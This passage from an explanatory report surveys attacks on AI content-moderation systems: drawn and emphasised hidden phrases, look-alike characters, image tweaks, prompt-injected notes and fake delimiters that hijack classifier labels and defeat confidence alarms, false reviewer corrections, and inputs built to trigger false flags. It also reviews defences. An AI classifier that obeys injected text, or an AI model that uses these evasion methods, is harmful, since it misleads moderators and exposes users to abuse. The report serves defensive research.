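Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art*, built a test called ToxASCII from words drawn in this way. They picked 269 styles of large lettering that they considered easy to read, and wrote 26 toxic phrases in each. An earlier version of the paper, *Read Over the Lines* (2024), reports tests on ten language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, and on three moderation tools: OpenAI's moderation service, Detoxify and Perspective API. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on all of them. For comparison, swapping characters for look-alikes fooled GPT-4o only 41% of the time.

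The language models could tell that the text contained large lettering but not what it spelled, and they often guessed "hello" or "hello world". GPT-4o noticed the lettering every time, so a platform could hold back all such posts, but it would also hold back a lot of harmless art. GPT-4o never noticed the large letters when the researchers filled them with ordinary sentences instead of symbols.

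These models date from 2024. *ASCIIBench* (2025) found no clear improvement a year later on a related task, classifying pictures made of characters. Given only the text, GPT-4o classified 76% correctly, and the newer but smaller GPT-5-mini 61%. Neither test included models from late 2026.

### Harmful words inside a friendly review

Drawn words take up a lot of space and look odd. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) used a less conspicuous method, placing short harmful phrases inside very positive reviews of hotels, films and other products and making the harmful words stand out. Their 108 layouts varied in whether the words stayed whole, where they appeared in the review, and how they were marked, such as with bold type, colour, highlighting or capitals.

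The researchers first tested which layouts people could read. In the first round, 120 people compared pairs of passages with the same hidden phrase and chose the one where it was easier to recognise. The best 21 layouts went on to a second round with 250 people, who each read 21 passages on a phone. For each passage, they said whether they had recognised all, some or none of the harmful content, and typed the words they had found. The researchers compared these answers with the hidden phrase, first with similarity software and then by hand. They counted an answer as a failure if it only copied words from the surrounding review.

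Recognition averaged 83% by the participants' own account and 80% after the check. The attack used ten layouts that reached at least 80%. The participants knew they were looking for harmful content, so someone scrolling past would probably notice less. But in two control surveys with only harmless texts, people reported harmful content about 3% of the time, so they weren't simply answering "yes".

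The attack was then tested on thirteen moderation systems from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Enkrypt AI. The table shows the share of harmful phrases that six of these systems caught before and after a single attempt with the layout that people recognised best (92%). The ranges cover five types of content, from insults to threats of violence.

| System | Caught, phrase alone | Caught, phrase in a review |
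|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75–98% | 0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 78–97% | 0–3% |
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 2–4% |
| Perspective API | 62–94% | 1–6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92–100% | 7–12% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 12–17% |

Yang and colleagues report that with up to three queries per phrase, detection was below 1% and human recognition was above 86%. The attacker tries one layout after another and stops when one gets through, so a phrase counts as detected only if the system catches all three versions. The chance of catching any single post is higher, as the table shows. Four older BERT-type classifiers, tested separately, caught 12% to 16% of the phrases after three attempts. But three queries are far fewer than the rewording programs needed, and a platform could hardly suspend an account for so few.

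Much of the effect comes from the friendly review. Mixing the harmful words into it without any emphasis got about 70% of them past Perspective, and highlighting raised this to 99%. Highlighting can't affect a classifier that receives only plain characters, so the extra gain probably came from formatting codes in the text or from where the words were placed. Highlighting mainly helps the attacker by showing readers which words belong together.

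TextBugger, the 2018 program that misspelt and replaced words, did much worse on the same material, getting 32.5% of the phrases past Perspective and 7.6% past GPT-4o. Perspective missed between 6% and 38% of the unaltered phrases, depending on the type of phrase, so TextBugger may have added very little to Perspective's misses.

### Undoing the substitutions

A platform can turn look-alike characters back into ordinary ones before the tokeniser runs. NFKC, a standard Unicode clean-up, converts variants such as circled letters into plain ones, but it does not convert Cyrillic letters into Latin ones because they belong to a different alphabet. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested NFKC as a defence for a program that detects AI-written text. A look-alike attack succeeded 41% of the time with or without NFKC, but 2% of the time once the researchers added a table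 that paired each look-alike with its Latin letter.

*Baszta* (2026) reports a smaller benefit for a Polish safety classifier. Six kinds of character change altered 8.7% of its labels, and undoing the changes before classification cut this to 3.0%. For look-alikes alone, the share fell from 5.5% to zero. But the developers were undoing their own changes, and a real attacker can pick characters that are missing from the table. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) reports that one model's recall on fraudulent emails fell from 93% to 51% when the table was empty, although a simpler word-based model was hardly affected.

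The clean-up adds almost no computing time, according to *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), so even a very large platform could run it on every post. The paper recommends against cleaning the training data, because that removes altered examples the model could learn from. The main difficulties are keeping the table current and handling false alarms. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), Unicode's full list of look-alikes converted 98% of the substituted characters, compared with 62% for a shorter, hand-picked table. Yet the full list failed to restore detection, and it caused four of nine AI-text detectors to mislabel more human writing as AI-generated. The shorter table caused no such increase. The full list probably did harm because it also changes some ordinary characters, for example by turning a zero into the letter O.

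Cleaning up characters does not stop attacks that draw words or scatter them through a review. Yang and colleagues also considered a platform that discards colour and formatting before classification. Capitals would remain, and about 80% of readers still recognised the hidden phrase when only capitals marked it. Readers would also still see the formatting that the classifier no longer receives. The platform could instead use the formatting to find bold or highlighted words and classify them separately, in addition to the full review.

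### Turning the post into an image and reading it back

Different strings of characters can look the same on a screen. A platform could therefore draw each post as an image and convert it back to plain characters with optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text from images. This should replace look-alike characters with ordinary ones and remove invisible characters.

In *When Vision Fails* (2023), Boucher, Blessing and colleagues got past this defence by adding small accent marks, which readers ignore but OCR misreads. Adding up to five marks per text cut the accuracy of an IBM toxicity classifier that used the defence from 87.6% to 31.8%. They then showed 194 people twelve marked texts, six of which had fooled the classifier. On those six, between 94% and 99% of readers gave the right answer. Deleting the marks before turning the text into an image stops this attack, but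 some languages use them to tell words apart.

OCR did not reliably read drawn words either. Berezin and colleagues tried two OCR programs and suggested shrinking or blurring the image so that only the large letters remained readable. Results varied with the lettering and the phrase. A system that reads only the large letters would also miss an insult written in the small ones. If emphasis picks out the words of a harmful phrase scattered through a review, ordinary OCR would return the review without the emphasis, and the phrase would stay hidden.

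This defence takes much more computation than a table of characters. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. If drawing and reading a post took a tenth of a second of processor time, that many posts would keep about 580 processors busy around the clock. Long posts take more time because the software has to divide them among several images, and Boucher and colleagues warn that splitting a word between images can cause further errors. A platform could save processor time by drawing only posts with unusual characters, but it would then miss attacks that use ordinary ones.

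### Models that take both text and images

Some newer models accept images, so they can receive a post as it appears on screen without a separate OCR step. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps with altered Chinese posts. They split characters into their visible parts or replaced some parts with similar shapes from other scripts. Two people who saw the altered characters without context identified 99% of them.

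Twelve recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly classified only 76% of the altered posts whose originals they had classified correctly. Their accuracy fell by just five percentage points because they also got many posts right that they had previously got wrong. The share of harmful posts they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other posts they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points.

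The next table shows how many correct decisions remained correct under attack in a smaller, balanced set of posts. All twelve models processed the text version, but only ten could process the images.

| Change to the characters | Kept, post as text | Kept, post as image |
|---|---|---|
| Split into parts | 83.6% | 78.1% |
| Parts replaced with look-alikes | 76.2% | 80.7% |

Using images instead of text helped with look-alike characters but hurt with split ones, so a platform that switched would exchange one weakness for another. Warning the models about deliberate alterations raised these figures by 1.0 to 1.5 points. The researchers advise against blocking posts just because they look unusual, since dialect, creative lettering and mixed scripts are often harmless.

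Models struggle to read large words made of small characters, even when the words are shown as images. Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Text Speaks Louder than Vision*, drew 100 negative words this way and asked models for the mood of each image. GPT-4o was right every time when the words were made of solid blocks, 4% of the time when they were made of capital letters, and never when they were made of smaller positive words. It labelled 80% of the images in that last group as positive, so an opinion-monitoring system that relied on it would count most of those negative words as praise. On the pictures in *ASCIIBench*, GPT-5-mini scored 61% when given text, 77% when given an image, and 73% when given both.

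Text hidden in photographs and drawings is even harder for classifiers to catch. *Making MLLMs Blind* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,700 images with harmful text that was tiny, partly covered, faint or worked into a scene. An image was included only if at least two of three people could read the text. GPT-5 passed 98.6% of the images as safe and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84.5%. Failure to read the text explains only part of this. When the text was disguised as part of an everyday object such as a receipt, GPT-5 copied out the hidden words in 58% of cases but still passed 99% of the images. About two-thirds of the collection came from online communities that try to evade moderation, so these rates don't show how often the models miss ordinary harmful images.

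When told to examine each image step by step, the largest Qwen model passed 83% of the harmful images instead of 90%, but its false positive rate rose from 1.5% to 4.2%. On a platform with a million harmless images a day, that increase would mean 27,000 more wrong flags. Generating the longer answers would also take more computing power.

### Gaps in commercial image moderation

Simple changes can get an image past a moderation service, even without hidden text. In tests from July 2026, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, made such changes to 1,000 pornographic images and sent them to services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI. The table covers only images that the service had flagged in their original form, and shows how many of these passed as safe after each change.

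| Change | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours inverted | 44% | 6% | 8% |
| Colour removed | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| Colour channels swapped | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Black and white specks added | 46% | 32% | 30% |

The specks visibly damage the image. The researchers limited the damage by requiring an automatic similarity score of at least 0.6, where 1 means identical, but this kind of score doesn't measure what a viewer would still recognise. An image with inverted colours is more clearly recognisable, because the outlines stay intact.

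These changes take almost no effort, and an attacker can apply the same edit to thousands of images. A platform could also check an inverted copy of every upload, but that would double the number of checks to counter a single trick.

OpenAI's moderation service flagged 1,337 of 11,605 memes, but passed 21% of those 1,337 once their colours were inverted. According to its documentation, the service checks for hate and harassment only in text. A platform that turned written posts into images and sent the service only the images would therefore lose both checks.

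## Instructions and false corrections aimed at language-model classifiers

Classifiers that follow a written policy are also open to prompt injection, in which a post contains text that the model treats as an instruction. The attacker can also present the injected text as a statement from someone with authority, and doesn't have to change the rest of the post. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, has reported injected text on real websites, including the first attempt it had seen to get past an AI ad-review system.

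### One stream of text

The single prompt that Liu and colleagues used for Meta's moderation tasks can also include the account's name, biography and recent posts. The account holder writes all of these, so an attacker can put text in any of them for the model to read alongside its instructions.

Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection. Someone could type a command into a form field meant for a surname, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the user's text separately from the command, so that the database never runs that text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this solution doesn't carry over to language models. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text before it, and has no inherent distinction between data and instructions. The NCSC therefore thinks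 it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

Developers use special tags to separate the system message, which holds their standing instructions, from the user's text and the model's reasoning. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify who is speaking more by style than by tag. They put identical passages inside different tags and trained a probe, a simple program, to predict the tag from the model's internal activity. When they then tagged a whole conversation about gardening, including a model's reasoning, as the user's text, the probe still gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning and 2% of being the user's words.

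Ye and colleagues also made 1,000 attempts to trick AI agents into leaking data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time where the probe measured the least confusion about the speaker and 70% of the time where it measured the most. A moderation classifier has a simpler job than an agent but reads the same kind of prompt, so it may give some of the moderation team's authority to a post that sounds like a note from the team.

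### A note that names the label

In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (November 2026), Yao, Zhou and colleagues tried such notes on five systems that companies offer over the internet. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, Moonshot's Kimi-K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash are general language models. Microsoft-Decision-1 and TypeSafe's Jev 1.14 are decision models, which choose among given options and don't write text.

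Each system sorted news articles into four topics. The researchers added a short note to the end of each article that presented a randomly chosen wrong topic as already confirmed. They counted a hijack if the system returned that topic. They left out articles that the system had assigned to that topic without the note, which left about 385 per system in the larger of two news tests. The note hijacked 65% of these articles on gpt-6-luna, 31% on Kimi-K3 and 30% on Qwen3.8-Flash, but 10% on Jev and 1% on Microsoft's model.

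An operator can't catch these errors by rejecting answers that aren't on the list of topics, because a hijacked answer is on the list.

### Why an alarm for low confidence misses hijacks

All five systems also give a probability for each label. An operator could treat the highest probability as the system's confidence and send an article to a human reviewer whenever that confidence is below a cutoff.

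Low confidence may help reveal when an injected text has hijacked a classifier's answer. Yao and colleagues tried fifteen injected texts on 200 articles and found that hijacked answers were usually less confident than normal ones. All five systems had an AUROC of 0.92 or 0.93, which is the chance that a randomly chosen hijacked answer is less confident than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

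The alarm can still miss most hijacks, because it has to stay silent on nearly all normal articles. On a platform with a million posts a day, an alarm that fires on 5% of normal posts would send about 50,000 of them to reviewers. Suppose a system gives 100 normal answers and 10 hijacked ones, and the operator sets the cutoff at 0.70 so that only five normal answers set off the alarm:

| Answers | Confidence | Alarm |
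|---|---|---|
| 90 normal | 0.95 or higher | No |
| 5 normal | 0.75 | No |
| 5 normal | 0.50 | Yes |
| 4 hijacked | 0.60 | Yes |
| 6 hijacked | 0.80 | No |

The four hijacked answers at 0.60 are less confident than 95% of the normal ones, and the six at 0.80 are less confident than 90%. The AUROC is therefore 0.92 (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.90), but the alarm misses six of the ten hijacks.

The real language models behaved much like this. With the cutoff set for 5% false alarms, the alarm missed between 36% and 73% of the simple note's hijacks. The higher figures come from the smaller test, which used only 100 normal articles to set the cutoff, so luck had a large effect on the result. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 articles from a set of 500 to choose gpt-6-luna's cutoff, the share of hijacks it missed was mostly between 24% and 64%. Allowing 10% false alarms cut the missed share to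 between 22% and 35% in the larger test, but took twice as much of reviewers' time.

Liu and colleagues found that scores from Meta's moderation models also cluster near 0 and 1. When a model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning usually determines the label, so the label's probability is close to one extreme. They spread the scores out by averaging over several separate runs, which takes more computing power. They did not test whether this helps to detect injected text.

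### Claiming certainty

An attacker can also raise the model's confidence in the hijacked answer. Yao and colleagues added a sentence to the note that described the label as certain and asked the model to give it full probability. The table compares the notes with and without this sentence in the larger news test. "Missed" is the share of hijacks that did not set off the alarm.

| System | Simple note: hijacked | Missed | With certainty claim: hijacked | Missed |
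|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 65% | 36% | 100% | 95% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 30% | 53% | 100% | 99% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1% | 2 of 2 | 75% | 77% |
| Jev 1.14 | 10% | 68% | 16% | 59% |

The alarm fails because confidence is not independent of the label. For Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, the researchers calculated it from the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer, so text that pushes the model towards a label also raises its confidence in that label. A version of the attack that did not mention probability, and only called the label certain and ruled out the others, still hijacked every article on the three language models.

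The systems also labelled film reviews as positive or negative. On this task, the alarm missed 98% to 100% of the hijacks that the certainty claim caused on the language models. On gpt-6-luna and Qwen3.8-Flash, confidence no longer separated hijacked answers from normal ones (AUROC 0.51).

A limit on queries would not have stopped this claim, because the researchers wrote it by hand without sending any. An attacker who can send queries does even better. Yao and colleagues used a search that combined handwritten phrases into 32 to 50 texts per system and tried each text on 20 articles, which took at most 1,000 queries per system. The best texts hijacked 95% of new articles on Microsoft's model and 78% on Jev, so the decision models' resistance to the first two notes is weak evidence that they would resist a determined attacker. The rewording programs described earlier start a new search for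 every post, but an attacker can reuse an injected text like this on any number of posts.

Consulting a second language model rarely helped. When the certainty claim misled one model, another gave the same wrong topic in 99% to 100% of cases. Rephrasing the question and shuffling the options did not help either. Jev worked better as the second system because the same note seldom misled it. An alarm that also fired whenever Jev disagreed missed only 22 of 192 hijacks on Kimi-K3 and 23 of 193 on Qwen3.8-Flash. But Jev and gpt-6-luna disagreed on 6% of normal articles, which alone exceeded the 5% limit on false alarms.

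### Marking the post as data

An operator can instead try to stop the model from obeying the post. Yao and colleagues first added a brief warning that the article was untrusted. The warning completely protected Microsoft's model against both notes, but the certainty claim still worked on 99% to 100% of articles with the three language models.

They then put markers before and after the article and added rules telling the model to treat everything between the markers as data and follow no instructions in it. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash received the rules in the system message, and hijacks fell from 100% to 2% on both. Accuracy on unaltered articles changed by no more than one percentage point on any system.

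On gpt-6-luna, success depended on where the rules were placed. The researchers also tested an attacker who knows the markers around the article and adds a fake closing marker before the note, so that the note seems to come from outside the article.

| Position of the rules on gpt-6-luna | Hijacked by certainty claim | Hijacked with a fake closing marker |
|---|---|---|
| After the question | 33% | 89% |
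| In the system message | 3% | 4% |
| In a system message that also states the task | 1% | 3% |

With the rules in the system message, the certainty claim hijacked only 1% to 3% of articles on all three language models. An operator who tested only the original note, with the rules placed after the question, would have badly underestimated the danger.

The system message may not always work this well. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions from different sources and scored almost 1.9 million replies. An instruction placed first in the system message lost most of its conflicts with later ones on every Qwen model tested, but on OpenAI's gpt-oss models it won most of the conflicts in which the model acted. The Qwen results may differ from the 2% on Qwen3.8-Flash because Laddha and colleagues tested older Qwen models and their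 system message only gave a competing instruction. Yao and colleagues' rules told the model how to treat any instruction in the article, which probably helped.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes markers, role labels and warnings as useful but not a hard security boundary. Yao and colleagues tested these defences only on English news, with one version of each, and compared positions on a single model. A moderation policy is longer than a list of four topics and requires more judgement, so an operator would need to repeat the tests on its own task.

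### False corrections from a reviewer

A platform may also give a classifier text from a trusted source, such as a human reviewer's comment on the classifier's first decision. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) tested the effect of incorrect comments.

A model first labelled a post as hateful or normal. The researchers then showed it the post again, with its own label and a comment attributed to a trained human annotator who disagreed, and asked for a final label. The comment argued either that a hateful post was harmless, which the researchers call whitewashing, or that a harmless post was hateful, which they call smearing. Some comments only stated the opposite label. Others added a reason specific to the post, a stricter or looser definition of hate speech, or both. GPT-5.1 wrote the reasons and people checked them.

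The table shows how comments with both a reason and a new definition affected six models on a collection of posts about stereotypes and social bias. Recall and the false positive rate refer to the label "hateful".

| Model | Recall before | Recall after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 56% | 10% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 64% | 20% | 61% |
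| Claude 4.5 | 83% | 34% | 11% | 59% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 85% | 38% | 33% | 94% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 60% | 9% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 75% | 1% | 29% | 92% |

Accuracy before the comments was a poor predictor of resistance to them. Claude 4.5 started with the highest overall accuracy, 86%, but a comment that only stated the wrong label lowered it to 42%. The same comment lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 84% to 81%. Gemma was much easier to push towards "hateful" than towards "normal", while Llama changed almost every correct "hateful" label. A platform that tested its model in only one direction could miss the larger weakness.

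A second comment with a different kind of argument lowered accuracy by a further 18% on average for GPT-5.1 and 30% for Qwen3. A neutral request to reconsider did not restore the original labels, and GPT-5.1 became even less accurate.

Making the models ignore reviewers would sacrifice the benefit of honest comments. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 76% to 97% when the comments argued for the correct label. The same tendency to change its answer lowered its accuracy to 22% when the comments were false.

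Lu and colleagues tested three defences in the prompt. Telling the model to set the reviewer's opinion aside raised Qwen3's accuracy from 22% to 44%, but raised Gemma's by only about two percentage points. A general request to check the final label helped Qwen3 less and Gemma about the same. Placing a correct comment before the false one gave the best overall accuracy, 54% for Qwen3 and 61% for Gemma. These figures are misleading because both models labelled most posts as hateful, which caught nearly every hateful post but also mislabelled 92% of the harmless ones on Qwen3 and 76% on Gemma. It is also hard to see how a platform could use this defence, since it would first have to know which comment was correct.

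### Who could supply a false correction

The experiment assumes that the attacker can write as the reviewer. The attacker could be a paid moderator who takes a bribe or favours one side, a volunteer moderator in an online community, or someone who has taken over a reviewer's account. Outsiders could also reach the model if the platform passes it the text of appeals or user reports. A comment labelled as a user's appeal might influence the model less than one from a trained annotator, but Lu and colleagues did not compare the two. An outsider could also put a fake reviewer's comment in the post itself, a prompt injection much like the notes that hijacked the news classifiers.

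A dishonest reviewer who has the final say gains little by persuading the model. Persuading it is more useful on a platform that removes or restores a post only when the reviewer and the model agree, because the reviewer then controls both decisions. The platform could prevent this by recording the model's label before anyone comments on it, and sending disagreements to a second person who has not seen the first reviewer's argument.

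### One injected opinion in a group's statement

In opinion monitoring, an injected instruction gains its author little if the system labels each post separately, because a critic who wants to count as a supporter can just write a supportive post. Exceptions include instructions aimed at the filter that removes automated accounts. Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, used rewritten or injected posts to reduce the accuracy of filters built on small, older language models by up to 48%. An injected instruction can gain its author much more when a model reads many people's opinions in one prompt, because it may change how the model treats the other opinions.

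Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis from Toulouse, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), tested this on models that draft consensus statements. The opinions came from a 2023 experiment in which 1,034 people in the UK discussed public policy questions, such as whether Scotland should leave the UK, in groups of about five.

For 62 of the questions, Gudiño-Rosero gave seven small language models a group's opinions and asked for a statement of the group's view. Gudiño-Rosero then replaced one opinion with an injected text and asked for a second statement. A BERT classifier labelled each statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing or ambiguous. The analysis kept only the 35,521 pairs in which the first statement matched the majority of the group.

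Groups without a clear majority were the easiest to misrepresent. When the injected text supported the proposal, 79% of ambiguous statements were reclassified as agreement, and 58% of those originally classified as disagreement also shifted. When it opposed the proposal, 49% of ambiguous statements and 35% of supportive ones were reclassified as disagreement.

Direct orders to the model and claims that the group could never agree worked better than emotional appeals, invented experts or false statistics. This suggests that the attacks worked more through instruction-following than through persuasion. But the measure counts any change of label as a success, so a text claiming that agreement is impossible succeeds if the model relabels a clear statement as ambiguous, even though the text persuades no one to take either side.

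On nearly all the models, attacks in line with the manifestos of right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, succeeded more often than attacks in line with those of left-wing parties, such as the Scottish National Party and the Greens. The parties took no part in the experiment. Texts supporting a proposal generally worked better than texts opposing it, so some of this gap could come from which proposals each group of parties supported.

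These rates probably overstate the effect of the injected instructions. The injected text replaced a real opinion and appeared to add a different one. In a group split three to two, replacing one majority opinion with its opposite would reverse the majority, so an accurate summary should change too. To separate this effect from that of the instructions, the experiment would have needed a comparison in which an ordinary opposing opinion replaced the same opinion.

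### What removing the injected opinion achieved

Gudiño-Rosero then built a three-step defence and tested it on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often the statement's position still changed after each added step.

| Defence | Statements that changed position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detect and delete injected opinions | 47.7% |
| Also convert each opinion to a stance and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
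| Also train the model to count the stances before it writes | 20.2% |

The detector, the language model GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, found 99.3% of the injected texts and wrongly flagged none of the real opinions. Yet deleting the flagged texts lowered the rate by only about ten percentage points. Most of the remaining changes therefore can't come from instructions the model read. They more likely come from the model's difficulty working out what the majority thinks, which the thesis also notes. That would explain why the largest improvement came from training the model to count. A version that used a calculator instead of this training reached 29.6%.

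The full defence also changed the position of about 15% of statements when nobody had attacked them, which is a serious problem for a group whose view a decision-maker will read only in summary. The detector's near-perfect result is probably a best case, because the injected texts came from 40 handwritten templates and did not try to avoid detection. Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study any published detector and write texts to get past it.

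In the original experiment, participants read several drafts, criticised them and chose the final statement, so they could reject a draft that misrepresented them. Each injected text made up about a fifth of the opinions that the model read. In a consultation with 50,000 responses, a single injected text would make up a much smaller share, unless someone submitted many copies. But few respondents would see a draft, and an official who read only the summary could not tell that an instruction had changed it.

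## Getting harmless posts flagged and overloading reviewers

Some attackers instead want a classifier to flag harmless posts. They may want to silence the people who wrote them, or to cause so many false alarms that the operator stops trusting the filter and loosens it. False flags can also fill the queue for human review, so that harmful posts wait longer. In opinion monitoring, when the filter that removes automated accounts wrongly flags a real person, that person's opinion is left out of the count. As described earlier, reviewers can cause such errors with false comments that make harmless text look hateful, but outsiders can also cause them by other methods.

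These attacks are hard to detect among ordinary moderation mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals in late 2025 at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. That could still be more than 100 million items, so a few thousand removals caused by an attacker would not noticeably change the total.

A single mistake can still matter a great deal to the person affected. In October 2026, Meta's automated systems suspended the No Kings Coalition's Instagram account during its nationwide protests against President Trump. According to The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026), Meta apologised and blamed a tool linked to Anthropic's Claude, which read posts and hashtags about four times faster than a person. The error was accidental, but an attacker who could cause it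 deliberately would need the suspension to last only a day.

### Text and images that set off safety filters

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for short texts that make a safety classifier reject any request they are attached to. They started from a harmful request and had a program shorten and scramble it until it no longer looked harmful but still set off the classifier. With full access to Llama Guard 3, Meta's open safety classifier, they found texts of about 30 characters that blocked more than 97% of harmless requests. Without that access, the texts they found blocked about 86% when placed at the start or end of the request, and 51% when placed at a random position. On GPT-4o, the texts blocked at most 16%.

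Two existing defences made the attack less successful, but they also made the classifiers too inaccurate to be useful. With either defence in place, the classifiers caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless ones.

The attacker also has to get the text into somebody else's message. Zhang and colleagues suggested breaking into the victim's software or offering people a ready-made template that contains the text. An attacker can't normally edit a stranger's post on a social network, so this method would work mainly on text that people copy from one another, such as a campaign's standard message.

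People copy images much more freely. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, a paper for the KDD data-mining conference, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless photographs so that safety filters would reject them. They tested four filters that read both text and images: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. Services use such filters to screen what people send to an AI model, such as a photo to edit.

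The attack program had full access to each filter. It adjusted the photograph's pixels in 2,000 small steps to bring the filter's internal representation of it closer to those of many violent, sexual or otherwise harmful images. No colour value could change by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The success rate rose from 38% with one harmful image to imitate to 82% with 50, because the program could learn what the images had in common.

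An attacker can't know what a user will ask for when sending in the photo, so the researchers tested each photo with ten requests that the program had not seen, such as removing the background. The filters had accepted almost all of the original photos but rejected the altered ones in 76% to 86% of cases. The attacker could also choose which label the filter applied. When the program imitated only violent or only sexual images, the filter gave the photo that label 77% to 81% of the time.

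Shi and colleagues judged the changes invisible based on examples and an automatic similarity measure, without surveying viewers. They offered no full defence, but they tested three simple treatments against a version of the attack with smaller changes, which succeeded 78% of the time. Smoothing the image was the most effective, lowering the success rate to 61%, while compressing it lowered the rate to 71%.

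The attack's main weakness is that it rarely works on a filter it was not made for. Photos altered for one of the four filters fooled the others less than 4% of the time. A platform that keeps its model private is therefore much safer than one that uses a downloadable model unchanged. A platform could also require two different filters to agree before removing an image. But harmful images that only one filter recognises would then stay up, and an attacker with copies of both could try to fool both at once.

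### False alarms from an attack detector

Some operators may add an attack detector, a second program that looks for signs that someone has altered a text to fool the classifier. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes a way to alter a text so that the detector raises an alarm while the classifier still labels the text correctly. A moderator who checks the alarm finds that the label is correct. A spammer could post harmless messages altered this way until the operator stops relying on the detector, and then go back to disguising real spam.

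RedHerring first ranks the words by importance, as in the café example. It then uses BERT to suggest words to add beside the most important ones, and searches for an addition that sets off the detector without changing the label. In one film review, adding "more" before "fresh" was enough.

Rusert tested the attack on news articles sorted by topic (AG News) and three collections of film reviews (IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2). The classifiers were ALBERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and BERT, with three of the four used on each collection. The three detectors work differently:

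- **WDR** removes each word in turn and examines how the classifier's output changes.
- **FGWS** replaces rare words with common synonyms and raises an alarm if the classifier's score drops.
- **UAPAD** adds a small disturbance to the input and raises an alarm if the label changes.

The table shows how far each detector's accuracy fell, in percentage points, averaged over the three classifiers.

| Texts | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
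|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 26 | 48 | 45 |
| IMDB | 20 | 71 | 21 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 54 | 70 | 49 |
| SST-2 | 55 | 60 | 41 |

The classifiers' own accuracy rose by an average of three to eight points, because RedHerring rejects any word that would cause a wrong label. In a separate test with T5, a language model that writes out its label, WDR and FGWS lost 68 to 80 points.

Some of these detectors performed poorly even before the attack. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews labelled by ALBERT, WDR raised an alarm on 45% of the unaltered texts, and RedHerring increased this to 94%. The attack was generally more effective on the two collections with the shortest texts, which averaged about 20 words, so it is a particular concern for platforms where most posts are short.

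Rusert also showed three people the classifier's label and the detector's verdict for each text, then asked them whether someone had altered it to trick the classifier. Their majority judgment matched the detector's verdict on 87% of 40 unaltered texts, 67% of 40 texts from an ordinary attack and 41% of 40 RedHerring texts. So they rejected many of the alarms, but the study didn't follow moderators over time to see whether they stopped using the detector. Calling the RedHerring alarms false is also questionable, since a program had altered those texts. A moderator who knew about RedHerring might see a run of such alarms as a reason to investigate the accounts that posted the texts.

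To use RedHerring, an attacker must query both the classifier and the detector and see their scores, which platforms usually hide. Rusert also proposed a simple defence: ignore the alarm when the classifier is very confident in its label. On AG News, with the cutoff at about 90% confidence, this raised the share of RedHerring texts that FGWS handled correctly from 35% to 83%, but it also raised the share of ordinary attacks that FGWS missed from 3% to 11%. The defence would also ignore alarms about posts that make the classifier confidently wrong, as the certainty claims described earlier did to language models. Retraining WDR on RedHerring's texts helped less, raising the share of new RedHerring film reviews it handled correctly from 3%–11% to 12%–16%.

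### Organised false reports

Anyone with an account can cause a false alarm by reporting a harmless post, without knowing anything about classifiers. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) describes mass reporting as a way to reduce the visibility of political and other public figures.

According to Meta, software decides on a reported post without a human reviewer when it can analyse the content. Posts that need human judgement join those that the company's own systems have found, and software ranks them all by how severe the harm could be, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. Reviewers used to spend most of their time on user reports, many of them about minor or clearly acceptable posts. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) adds that automation helps to deal with identical reports, so reviewers don't have to check the same thing repeatedly.

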